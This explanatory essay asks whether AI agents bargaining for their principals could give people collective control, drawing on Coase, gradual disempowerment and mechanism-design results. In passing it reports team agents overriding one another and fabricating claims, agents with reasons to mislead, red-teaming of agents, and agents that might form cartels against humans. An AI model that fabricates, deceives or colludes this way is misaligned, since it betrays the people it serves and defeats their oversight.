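# Can AI Agents Negotiating for Their Principals Turn Individual Control into Collective Control?

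## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates and makes agreements for one person or organisation, its principal. People are handing more tasks to AI agents, and those agents increasingly encounter agents that serve somebody else. Some researchers hope that if bargaining between delegates required very few resources, and their agreements were very dependable, large groups of people might jointly choose outcomes that none of them can choose alone. This hope rests on the difference between individual and collective control, which exists even when every delegate is perfectly faithful to its principal.

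Suppose 100 people each have an obedient delegate. Each delegate can take an action that raises its own principal's payoff by 3 and lowers the payoff of each of the other 99 people by 0.1. If *m* of the other delegates act, a principal gets 3 − 0.1*m* if their own delegate acts and −0.1*m* if it doesn't, so acting is better by 3 whatever the others do. Every delegate therefore acts, and everyone ends up with 3 − 9.9 = −6.9. Everyone would have got 0 if no delegate had acted.

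No delegate malfunctioned here. All 100 people had individual control, meaning that each could direct, correct and stop their own delegate, but it did not help them. Any principal who stopped their delegate would have ended at −9.9 instead of −6.9.

The 0.1 that each of the others loses is an externality. An externality is an effect, good or bad, that an action has on someone who did not agree to it. To avoid these losses, the group needs an agreement that all 100 will abstain. Each person would give up 3 and avoid losing 9.9. The agreement would also have to hold even though each person could still gain 3 by breaking it while the other 99 abstain.

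Game theorists have studied such cases for decades. *Collective Action Problems*, a section of an AI safety textbook, explains that rational AI agents can together produce outcomes that none of them wants, so making each AI system reliable does not remove all the risk. The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a stronger claim. He thinks that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency, by giving people AI systems aligned with them, might hasten a destructive outcome. Suppose that, in the example, only 20 of the 100 people know how to take the action at first. Each of them ends at 1.1, and the other 80 end at −2. If helpful delegates then enable everyone to take the action, all 100 end at −6.9.

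*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes the distinction by separating problems of control, where an agent fails to follow its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. Either kind can arise because the players have different preferences or because they lack the competence to satisfy them. In the 100-person case, competence is perfect, and the problem comes entirely from the conflict between what is good for one principal and what is good for the rest.

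The incompetence of present-day agents makes the problem worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each agent served one user. The teams produced worse group outcomes in every environment. Without a communication channel, they collapsed completely in two environments, and even with one, substantial gaps remained between the teams and the single agent. In a personal-assistant setting, the single agent fulfilled a targeted user request about twice as often as the teams did. The team agents stalled as their numbers grew, overrode one another's actions and fabricated claims. Better models may well stall less, but it is harder to guess whether they will fabricate less, since an agent bargaining for one side can have a reason to mislead the other.

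### Why a good outcome is not yet collective control

The single agent in that experiment got a better result for the group, but we can't tell from that who chose it. Collective control means that principals can together choose among outcomes that depend on everyone's actions, and can later change their choice.

In the example of the 100 people, suppose the company running all their delegates blocks the action. Everyone then gets 0. This outcome is efficient, in the sense that the total could not be higher, but the principals had no part in choosing it. A year later, the action becomes worth 12 to whoever takes it. If all 100 act, each person gets 12 − 9.9 = 2.1, so everyone would like the block lifted, but the company decides whether to lift it.

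If the principals made an agreement themselves but could never reopen it, they would be just as stuck. A useful agreement must bind each principal individually, or the temptation of 3 will lead principals to break it, but it must also let all of them revise it together.

Collective control also comes in degrees, and nobody has full collective control today. Even if most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a particular data centre, they could not reliably make that happen, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way, often for good reasons. AI delegates should therefore be judged by whether they would give people more collective control than they have now, or preserve control they are about to lose.

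### The Coase theorem

The idea that bargaining can deal with externalities goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he objected to the usual way of treating a smoky factory, which was to ask how to restrain its owner, because restraint harms the owner. He thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whether from the smoke or from the restraint, and that under certain conditions the parties will achieve this by bargaining.

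Suppose a factory owner gains 60 from polluting while a neighbour loses 100. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the owner must buy permission to pollute. The owner would pay at most 60 and the neighbour would want at least 100, so they make no deal and the air stays clean. If the owner instead has the right to pollute, the neighbour will pay up to 100 to stop the smoke, and the owner will accept anything above 60. At a price of 80, for example, each is 20 better off than with no deal. The air is clean under both rules, but the neighbour is 80 poorer and the owner 80 richer under the second.

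If the factory's gain were 150, the smoke would continue under both rules. The owner would pay the neighbour between 100 and 150 for permission under the first rule, and nothing under the second. So whether the smoke continues depends on whether the factory's gain exceeds the neighbour's loss, while who pays whom depends on the starting rights, meaning who is entitled to what before bargaining begins.

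Coase applied the same logic to cattle that stray onto a farmer's crops. A third steer in the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher must pay for damage, keeping that steer costs $3. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have it removed, and keeping it means turning that money down. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the rancher chooses the same herd size.

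The name "Coase theorem" came later. In *The Coase Theorem*, Medema and Zerbe (1998) trace the first formal statement to George Stigler in 1966. They find that all the versions since then claim that bargaining leads to an efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the rights, and some add that the outcome itself will be the same. They also note that nobody had formally proved the theorem, and that economists instead argued over whether it holds under particular sets of assumptions.

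Those assumptions can be demanding. A version from 1982 requires, among other things, two parties to each bargain, perfect knowledge of one another's production and profits, a costless court system and no wealth effects (how rich a party is must not alter what it would pay). It also assumes that parties strike mutually advantageous bargains when there are no transaction costs, so the conclusion does not follow merely from AI delegates lowering those costs.

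Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them, and checking and enforcing the agreement. Coase called a world without them "very unrealistic", and much of his article concerns what happens when they are high. Suppose the factory owner has the right to pollute, and reaching and policing a deal costs 50. The deal would gain only 40 (the neighbour's 100 less the owner's 60), so nobody makes it and the smoke continues. If the neighbour instead has the right to clean air, the air is clean without a deal. When bargaining costs more than the deal would gain, the starting rights determine the outcome as well as the payments.

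If AI delegates could do the same work for 5, the deal would become possible again, and the AI policy researcher Séb Krier bases his proposal for such delegates on that possibility. But Coase, who thought economists generally overrated government regulation, still judged that it might improve on the market in ordinary cases of smoke nuisance, where "a large number of people are involved" and the costs of private bargaining may be high.

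The 100-person case suggests that involving many people causes problems even when negotiation is free. Suppose one person's delegate is about to take an action worth 3 to that person. Each neighbour would lose 0.1, and so would pay at most 0.1 to prevent it. At least 31 neighbours must contribute before their joint offer exceeds 3, and that offer would stop only one person out of 100. Easy negotiation makes it possible to assemble such a pool, but people may not pay into it.

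Coase also set aside "questions of equity" when he wrote that, with costless transactions, all that matters is that rights are well defined and legal results are predictable. This was reasonable for his purpose, which was to compare the value of production under different arrangements. But it leaves out much that matters for collective control, since a neighbour who pays 80 for clean air enters the next bargain in a very different position from one who has a right to it.

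### Gradual disempowerment and the dispute over AI delegates

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version of the same problem, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI takeover. The paper argues that the economy, culture and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives people leverage that is easy to overlook because they have always had it. If AI takes over the work, people lose that leverage. Their open influence also weakens, because people without wages have less to spend, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content, much like states that live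 on oil revenue now. Firms and governments that are slower to replace people fall behind those that are not. Damage in one system also spreads to the others, for example when companies use new wealth to shape policy. The paper stresses that all this can happen while each AI system follows its specification.

The argument is a projection from incentives, backed by historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers still need ways to measure how far the process has gone, and they don't claim to have a concrete plan for stopping it. Their partial remedies include AI delegates "who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" while keeping up with the competition that is pushing humans out. They also recommend investing in tools for collective cooperation and bargaining. They caution that making it easier for people to influence these systems will not be enough, since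 it is unclear whether even a direct democracy would serve its citizens better in the long run.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts far more weight on the delegates. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, wrote that an aligned and competitive AI representative for every human would resolve most of these concerns, provided it arrived before people had lost their power. Such a representative could invest its principal's wealth as skilfully as anyone else's. It could also warn the principal when shareholders were losing their grip on a company, or voters on a government. Greenblatt would welcome AI-enabled contracts and coordination too, though he thought them tricky to advance at the time. (He spent about an hour and a half on the post and called the proposals quick guesses.)

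David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had already responded to this line of thought in online discussion of the paper. He wrote that even fully aligned personal representatives will not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He was not certain, and said his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined local governments in an arms race, each with its own highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a halt, but they might also race to commit themselves first, or the weaker side might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of where it would lead.

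In his second scenario, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. The representatives see what is coming, but they control a small and shrinking share of the wealth. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell the forest and then go broke paying rent, although no negotiation has failed.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Greenblatt's representatives mostly protect a person's position relative to others. In the 100-person case, every delegate does that perfectly and nobody falls behind anybody else, yet everyone is at −6.9. A warning would not have helped, because a principal who foresees the whole disaster still does better by acting. So even if Greenblatt is right that faithful representatives would keep humans in charge of their shares of the world, humans might still be unable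 to decide anything together. Duvenaud says the main question is how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, "we might be fine"; if it is hard, people may bring about a bad outcome they can plainly foresee. This is close to Coase's problem of transaction costs, although Duvenaud's arms race and his monkeys both suggest difficulties that easier negotiation would not remove. Jan Kulveit later argued in a post that individual AI representatives do not solve gradual disempowerment.

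### The claim as a chain

The claim that AI delegates could turn individual control into collective control combines several claims, all of which must be true. These extend beyond whether an agreement binds, because the parties can find, sign and keep a deal that still falls short of collective control.

1. The delegates find the deal. Among all the things they could agree on, they discover one that leaves their principals better off, as a pact to abstain would in the 100-person case.
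2. All the needed parties consent. Nobody whose agreement is essential becomes a holdout, who refuses or demands more than their true minimum in order to get a better price.
3. They join. People who would enjoy the benefits anyway still sign up and carry their part of the cost, instead of free riding on those who do.
4. The deal binds. Something outside the parties' goodwill makes breaking it unprofitable, which for the 100 people means a penalty larger than 3.
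5. The strong do not dictate its terms. A party with better starting rights, or a better outside option (what it gets if there is no agreement), can otherwise leave the rest with a choice in name only.
6. Outsiders count. The deal takes account of people it affects who have no delegate in the negotiation.
7. The deals together steer the whole. Many separate bargains, each sensible for those who made it, add up to a direction for the economy or the state that people have chosen and can still change.

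## How AI delegates would negotiate a shared outcome

Before AI delegates can give people a say over anything shared, they have to find an agreement worth making. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, describes in detail how they might do this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He thinks governments resort to blunt rules, such as closing a street to all traffic, largely because the people involved can't afford to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. AI might do for pennies work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees, so he wants each person to have an AI agent as a personal advocate.

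### The truck and the clean-air fee

In Krier's best-known example, a diesel truck's planned route passes the home of a child with asthma. The truck's delegate either pays the residents a "clean air fee" or sends the truck another way. Krier gives no figures, but suppose 40 households live on the street and a detour costs the delivery company £3.

Each household's delegate first has to learn how much the fumes matter to its principal. Krier expects it to do this through long conversations, adjustable settings and continuous learning as the principal's views change. For instance, it should learn that its principal tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. Suppose 39 households would accept one passing truck for 2p each, while the family of the child with asthma wants £1.50.

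The truck's delegate also has to find out whom the truck would affect. In Krier's version, the residents' delegates broadcast a price for entering the street, so the truck's delegate doesn't have to search for them. Krier acknowledges that this requires a lot of shared infrastructure, including protocols that let many parties find one another.

The prices on this street add up to 39 × £0.02 + £1.50 = £2.28. That is less than the £3 cost of the detour, so the truck's delegate pays and the company saves 72p. If a second family also wanted £1.50, the total would be £3.76 and the truck would go round. (Any fees charged by households on the other route would add to the cost of the detour.) In both cases, a ban would keep the truck out and a street without rules would let it through for free. Krier also wants prices to depend on who is asking. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital,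 the other delegates drop their prices to zero, or even pay to clear her way, because their principals want her to get there quickly.

As with Coase's factory, the deal is worth making only if bargaining costs less than the deal saves. At 5p each, the 40 agreements would cost £2, far more than the 72p saving, but at a tenth of a penny each they would cost only 4p.

Payment would go through escrow, an account that holds money until someone meets a condition. In the truck example, escrow could release the money once a location record showed that the truck had entered the street. Krier proposes automated escrow, along with reputation systems, because enforcing such a small contract in the usual way could cost more than the contract is worth. If the company still refuses to pay, he would rely on the courts.

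The calculation depends on the £1.50, which is the hardest number to get right. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that a principal may be unable to state their preferences fully, and that an agent may misread the ones they do state. They expect agents to do better when preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly trades off price against speed, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors in reporting them can spread. Few parents have ever put a price on a slightly higher risk of an asthma attack, so their preference may be hard to state even though letting a truck past seems as simple a decision as selling a house.

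People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If the family would pay 60p to keep the truck away but would want £1.50 to let it in, the street's total is £1.38 using the first amount and £2.28 using the second. If the detour cost £2, the truck would come through in the first case and go round in the second. Krier leaves open whether a delegate should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully.

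Each of the 40 households sets its own price, and the truck's delegate compares the total with the cost of a detour. Even when every figure is accurate, the households don't decide anything together. Prices can change within seconds, and Krier likens the result to a thermostat. But residents who wanted to end through traffic on their street would have to act as a group.

### Ten thousand residents and a factory

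As an example of a group, Krier describes a town of 10,000 residents whose delegates learn that a factory wants to increase its emissions. The delegates form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name one non-negotiable price for the whole town. He compares the coalition to a digital union that can stand up to concentrated wealth.

Suppose the factory would gain $6m from polluting. The pollution would cost 9,000 of the residents $100 each and the other 1,000, who have weak lungs, $3,100 each, or $4m in total. No resident would pay a $10,000 legal bill alone to avoid losing $3,100. Split among all 10,000 residents, the bill would be $1 each, but somebody would first have to contact them, ask what they want and get them to agree on a demand. AI delegates could do that work cheaply. If they then ask for $5m and the factory accepts, the residents as a group and the factory each gain $1m.

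Krier says much less about how the coalition would settle on its price or share the money. If everyone gets $500, the 9,000 are $400 better off and the people with weak lungs are $2,600 worse off. To leave nobody worse off, the payments have to depend on each resident's losses, which gives all residents a reason to exaggerate their own. Krier's answer to exaggeration is a voluntary bargaining club that makes one offer for all its members. Refusing to negotiate could also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, for example if the residents insisted on $5m and the factory's gain were only $4.5m. And the demand gives the residents leverage only if they are entitled to refuse the pollution.

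A coalition that forms this quickly also needs to verify that its members exist. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents will make it harder to detect Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. If the $5m were split equally, someone who added 1,000 fake residents to the town would collect about $450,000. One remedy is for each person to prove that they are a unique human, for example with an iris scan. The chapter describes this as promising for privacy as well as security, but it would require mass adoption and substantial changes to existing systems.

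### Deciding by money or by votes

In the negotiations described so far, willingness to pay determines the outcome. Krier also describes a second mode, in which each person gets an equal vote regardless of wealth. Delegates would switch between the two, using willingness to pay for commercial matters such as delivery routes and votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood.

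The modes can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose the residents vote on the factory's offer of $500 each. It passes by 9,000 to 1,000, although it leaves the minority $2.6m worse off, because a vote measures how many people object, not how strongly. Prices reflect how strongly people object, but also how much they can afford to pay. Suppose a nightclub would pay $1m to open in a neighbourhood of 900 poor households, each of which can pay at most $1,000 to keep it out. The nightclub outbids them by $1m to $900,000, although the households would win a vote regardless of their wealth. If each household could afford $2,000, they would outbid the nightclub without objecting any more strongly than before.

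Much of the collective control therefore lies with whoever assigns an issue to one mode or the other, and Krier doesn't say who that is. His own examples conflict. He reserves neighbourhood character for voting, yet when a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, he has the developer's agent find the price at which every homeowner would agree. Elected governments could assign the issues, and Krier does leave starting rights to democratic politics. But the delegates would then be working within a collective choice that people had made by older means.

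Krier would also like delegates to improve those older means. He imagines a continuous "liquid democracy" in which people can lend their vote on a particular subject to someone they trust, while delegates deliberate over policy for their principals. He admits that this could let residents block construction near their homes on an unprecedented scale, but he considers that a design problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

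### Mediators, auditors and shared infrastructure

In an early draft from 2026, Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a hopeful counterpart to that paper. Ammann warns that one actor could come to dominate everyone else, or that competition could wear away whatever doesn't help people compete. To avoid both, Ammann proposes a coalition of humans and AI systems that keeps finding deals which benefit some members and harm none. Its members would need to understand the world and their own interests well, bargain efficiently, and have good reason to trust that others will keep their promises. That trust would rest on technology that protects private information and is hard to game.

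Personal delegates would help with much of this, but Ammann considers them insufficient without shared infrastructure, including ways for people to check their delegates' work. The coalition would also spend part of its gains on public goods such as better cyberdefence and early detection of epidemics. This would bring it closer to collective control than a truck paying a fee, because the same group keeps making decisions together. Ammann assumes that AI progress stays fairly gradual, that nobody gains a decisive advantage, and that defence takes few enough resources, relative to attack, for the coalition to have some left over. Ammann thinks the last condition is likely to hold but calls it an empirical question.

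*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes delegates that negotiate through a neutral AI mediator. In the factory case, the residents' delegate could tell the mediator in confidence that the residents need at least $4m, and the factory's delegate could say that the factory would pay up to $6m. The mediator could then propose $5m without revealing either number. The factory might pay less if its delegate falsely reported a limit of $4.2m. Forethought acknowledges that no design can remove every incentive to lie without giving up many good deals, but it hopes to make lying rarely worthwhile.

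Forethought's delegates also go back to their principals with questions about important matters, and they return with a proposal rather than a signed contract. This protects individual control better than Krier's instant coalition does, but it is slower, since 10,000 people can't read and approve anything in a nanosecond. Hardly anybody would want to be asked about a truck worth 2p, but a delay of a few weeks seems acceptable for a factory that may operate for 30 years.

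Once there is a deal, Forethought would have an AI auditor monitor it. The auditor could read all of the factory's records, report whether emissions had stayed within the limit and how complete its access had been, and then delete its copy, so that residents could check compliance without learning trade secrets. If the two sides disagreed, an AI arbitrator would gather evidence, hear both sides, explain its ruling and release the money from escrow. The loser could pay for a further review, and ultimately go to human auditors or the courts. Forethought says that using this system for high-stakes negotiation would require security that isn't possible today, and that no one can yet fully verify an arbitrator's neutrality. It also warns that confidential coordination tools would help price-fixers and people plotting coups. On balance it still favours speeding up some versions, though it isn't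 yet sure which.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for work on such tools. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a programme of nearly £50m, borrows Krier's truck as an example of what agents could do. ARIA is betting that researchers can make progress on coordination separately from intelligence and alignment, "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". They would use cryptography and secure hardware, which can prove certain facts about what a computer did. For instance, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision.

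ARIA divides the task into four parts. An agent turns its user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, negotiates a joint policy with other agents, designs a protocol to carry it out, and reports back in a form the user can check. In the programme's competitions, agents earn points for completing their tasks and keeping to their security policies, while "red teams" try to make them fail. The scores should show a great deal about whether a delegate can deal safely with strangers, but not whether a group of principals ended up with the outcome it would have chosen. ARIA also lists the risk that agents skilled in cryptography could form cartels against humans.

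Krier thanks a co-author of ARIA's thesis for comments on his essay, ARIA thanks Ammann, and Ammann thanks Krier, so the agreement among these proposals isn't independent support for them. Economists who study markets would be a better check on the proposals' shared premise.

### Which costs fall, and which appear

Shahidi and colleagues accept much of that premise. They think AI agents could handle most of the activities that create transaction costs, from learning prices to monitoring compliance, at very low marginal cost. An agent's time isn't scarce in the way a person's is, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them far in advance. Their example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

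But making bargaining easier also leads to more of it. The chapter's main example is the job market, where AI makes it easy to write a tailored cover letter, so employers receive many more applications and have more trouble picking the right candidate. Each applicant acts sensibly but slightly disadvantages the others. This congestion is itself an externality, so a tool meant to solve collective action problems can create a new one.

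Delegates in the town of 10,000 could produce the same effect. There are 49,995,000 possible pairs among them, and even if a message takes no effort to send, the recipient still has to deal with it. A commenter on Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, raised this point and added that suppliers may not find it worthwhile to bargain with consumers at all, even if they sometimes lose a whole coalition as a result. The commenter proposed fairly large institutions as intermediaries, and Krier himself suggests agents that aggregate at the level of a neighbourhood or city. One such agent could replace thousands of conversations, but it would also have to choose which compromises to put forward, so residents would need some control over it as well as over their own delegates.

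Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to counter capable shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. The internet is a precedent, since price differences for the same goods largely persisted even though many economists predicted that easier searching would eliminate them. Consumers' agents may also hide information to get a better price.

David Rothschild, an economist who wrote a response to the chapter, argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that large platforms can deliberately keep transaction costs in place. He says the cost of communication might fall to almost nothing if agents could talk freely across services, but platforms can hold on to their customers by restricting which agents may communicate inside them. The more hopeful accounts mostly treat transaction costs as a technical obstacle, which makes it easy to overlook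 that some businesses earn income from them.

Another of Krier's readers objected that some transaction costs are useful signals, because a person who bears them shows that they care or are able. A complaint about trucks that a delegate sends unprompted is a much weaker signal than one that a resident gives up an evening to make at a council meeting. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore such signals artificially, for example by charging people to post. A charge would reduce the number of posts, but it would measure wealth along with concern, which is the weakness that Krier's equal votes were supposed to avoid.

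Delegates can miss a good deal because their negotiating rules are incompatible. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) imagine an author's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals, facing a buyer's agent that walks away after two, before it can receive the discount that would have closed the deal. In another hypothetical case, a dozen agents ask to license the same work at once, the author's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises its price, and all twelve leave. People make such mistakes too, but software can repeat one across thousands of negotiations before anybody notices. This looks like the easiest objection here to meet, since a mediator that knew both sides' limits would see that a deal was possible, and a flexible agent could ask the other side what would get it to agree.

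### From sketches to practice

Some pieces of this already exist. The internet company Cloudflare now lets website owners charge AI crawlers for visiting their pages. Like the truck's fee, this puts a price on a burden that visitors used to impose for free, but each owner sets the price for their own site, so no group has to agree on anything. Jurcys and Fenwick have released chatbots trained on their own publications, which they share with students, but they have only imagined letting these chatbots charge for access.

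Research on harder cases is under way. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* (Marro) describes an exploratory project, funded by ARIA, in which a small team studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules of interaction. ARIA's main programme offers grants of £100,000 to £3m for tools and basic research. Its ARIA Arena, a physical site in the UK, is due to open in early 2027. AI agents there will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products while other teams try to exploit them. This will test delegates under far more pressure than a thought experiment about a truck can, but running a business among rivals is a different problem from the one the residents of a street face.

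## Holdouts and hidden valuations

Suppose a developer wants to buy out ten neighbouring homeowners and needs every plot. The project is worth 12 per plot to the developer. Each owner's minimum price is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and only the owner knows which. The average minimum is 10, so the project would usually create value.

When an owner's delegate asks for 15, the developer can't tell whether the owner needs that much or is a holdout who would take 5. A faithful delegate doesn't solve this problem, because it will ask for 15 if that pays the owner better. Exchanging more free messages doesn't make the delegates' claims more believable.

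### Two parties and one object

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the smallest case, in which one seller has one object and one buyer wants it. Each knows their own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a range. The ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure that a trade is worth making. They looked for a bargaining procedure with four properties:

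- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Honesty is each party's best strategy if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever their valuation.
- No outsider puts in money.

They proved that no procedure has all four, provided that every valuation in each range is possible.

A procedure that tolerates some lying can't do better. When both parties play their best strategies in a bargaining game, however many rounds it has, a broker could produce the same result. The broker would ask each party in confidence for their true valuation, work out what they would have done in the game, and carry out the outcome. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, they could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so their strategy wasn't the best one. Every game therefore has an honest equivalent (economists call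 this the revelation principle), and the impossibility extends to anything two AI delegates could say to each other, with or without a neutral mediator.

The loss can be modest. If both valuations are equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, the best possible procedure makes a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least £25 above the seller's. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a minimum of £40 asks for about £52 and a buyer with a maximum of £60 offers about £48, so they do not trade and miss a gain of £20. On average, the two sides capture 84% of the possible gains. Capturing the rest would require an outsider to contribute at least £16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average gain if every efficient trade took place.

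Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. A fixed price also works if everyone knows that the buyer's valuation is above some number and the seller's is below it.

### From two parties to a hundred

Larger groups do much worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They proved, under very mild conditions, that when valuations are private and independent, the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which the probability goes to zero even though everybody knows that "yes" is efficient.

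The example of the ten homeowners shows why. The simplest scheme offers everyone a flat price of 12. Any owner whose minimum is 15 refuses, so the project goes ahead only if all ten have the low minimum, which has a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Yet the project is worth doing whenever at least three of the ten have the low minimum, which happens about 95% of the time.

A cleverer scheme pays 15 to owners who report a high minimum and 10.10 to those who report a low one, and goes ahead only if at least six report low. Suppose an owner's minimum is 5. If they report it honestly, the scheme goes ahead if at least five of the other nine also report low. The probability of that is 50%, so they expect to gain 0.5 × 5.10 = 2.55. If they pretend to need 15, they would gain 10, but at least six of the other nine must then report low. That has a probability of only 25.4%, so they expect to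 gain 2.54, slightly less than by being honest. The developer slightly overspends when exactly six owners report low, but more than makes up for it when more do.

This scheme produces a deal 38% of the time. It works only because the developer is ready to abandon projects with three, four or five low-minimum owners, even though these projects are all worth doing. Without that threat, every owner would ask for 15.

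To see the limit on any scheme, let q_L be the chance of a deal after an owner reports a low minimum, and q_H the chance after a high report. An owner who really needs 15 must receive at least 15q_H on average, or they would be better off staying out. An owner who needs only 5 could pose as one who needs 15 and would then gain at least 15q_H − 5q_H = 10q_H. To make honesty worthwhile, the scheme must let them gain at least that much when they report truthfully, so their average payment has to be at least 5q_L + 10q_H. Half of the owners are of each kind, so the average payment per owner is at least

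(25q_H + 5q_L)/2.

The developer can afford 12 per owner when there is a deal, or 6(q_H + q_L) per owner on average. The payments fit within this budget only if q_H is at most 7/13 of q_L, so a high report must cut the chance of a deal almost in half.

One report can matter that much among ten owners, but in a large group it barely changes the outcome, so q_H and q_L are nearly equal. One can then be about half the other only if both are close to zero. With ten owners, the best possible scheme produces a deal 41% of the time. With 100 owners, the project is almost always worth doing, but the best scheme produces a deal less than 0.4% of the time.

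The difficulty depends on how much the developer can pay each owner. If the project were worth 15 per owner, a flat price of 15 would satisfy everybody. So a pact avoids this obstacle if it brings each person far more than anyone could plausibly demand for joining, though it may face others.

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the incentive with a town and a polluting factory, much like Krier's. If each resident has a right to clean air, residents overstate how much the pollution would hurt them to get more compensation. If the factory has the right to pollute, residents understate the harm to contribute less towards buying the factory off. As the town grows, a single lie becomes less likely to ruin the deal, but the liar still gains just as much money from it.

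History offers some support. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, cite research on American oil fields, where owners who share a field do better by running it as a single unit than by racing to pump. This was generally agreed, yet as late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not completely unified. The high cost of negotiation may explain part of that, so the evidence isn't a clean test of the theory. But the theory is also optimistic in assuming that people accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal. It ignores the owner who turns down a good offer in the hope of a better one.

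### The bargaining club and the tax on claims

Krier anticipates that a homeowner might name an absurd price. In his bargaining club, each member privately enters the minimum they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier says honesty is then the smartest move, because overstating risks killing the deal and "padding your number doesn't boost your check" when everyone receives a common clearing price.

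Whether that is true depends on how the club sets the price. If the highest request sets it, owners can gain by asking for more than they need. Suppose all ten owners would take 5. Honest requests produce a price of 5, but an owner who enters 12 raises the price to 12 for everyone, and the developer can still afford it. If the requests don't affect the price, as when the club asks who would accept 12, owners lose nothing by being honest. But any owner who needs 15 still blocks the sale, and the probability of success is back to 0.1%.

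A club could also add up the owners' requests and share the money equally. If five owners ask for 5 and five ask for 15, the total is 100 and each receives 10. The developer would agree, but the owners who asked for 15 would be selling for 5 less than their minimum. Making them do so would conflict with Krier's aim that the club speak with one voice "without surrendering property rights".

Common prices keep people honest in some auctions. If the developer needed only six of the ten plots, it could buy the six cheapest and pay each seller the seventh-lowest asking price. A seller's asking price would then affect whether they sell, but not how much they are paid. This doesn't work when the developer needs all ten plots, because there is no eleventh owner to set the price. When some people can be left out, larger numbers help, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many proofs that ordinary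 trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This may apply to Krier's truck if several streets lead to its destination, since the truck can avoid a street where the price is too high.

Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of whatever price they claim, to discourage them from inflating it. At 10% a year, an owner who claims 15 instead of 5 pays 1 more each year. This discourages inflated claims if a buyer is unlikely to appear. But if there is a 20% chance that a buyer will appear this year and pay the claimed price, inflating it brings in an extra 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which is more than the extra tax.

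The tax also falls on honest people with a lot to lose. In the town of 10,000, the residents with weak lungs would lose $3,100 each from the factory's pollution, and the others $100. At 10%, the first group would pay $310 a year to have their harm counted, and the second $10. Residents could save money by claiming less, and could still refuse the factory's offer if their claim didn't oblige them to accept that price. In the usual version of such a tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, owners must sell to anyone who pays the price they declared. This makes low claims risky, but an owner who adds $1 to an honest claim gains, on average, $1 times the yearly chance of a sale, and pays $1 times the tax rate. Owners therefore do best by being honest only if the tax rate matches their yearly chance of a sale, which differs from owner to owner. The obligation to sell also removes the veto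 that the club was meant to preserve.

Another of Krier's guardrails requires a coalition that vetoes a project to reimburse the people who lose by the veto. Suppose nine of the homeowners would accept 5 and the tenth really needs 15. If the tenth refuses a price of 12, the other nine each miss a gain of 7, so the tenth would owe them 63 for declining to sell at a loss of 3. Calculating that bill also requires knowing the minimum prices of the other nine, who would now gain by understating them.

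### Valuations that move together

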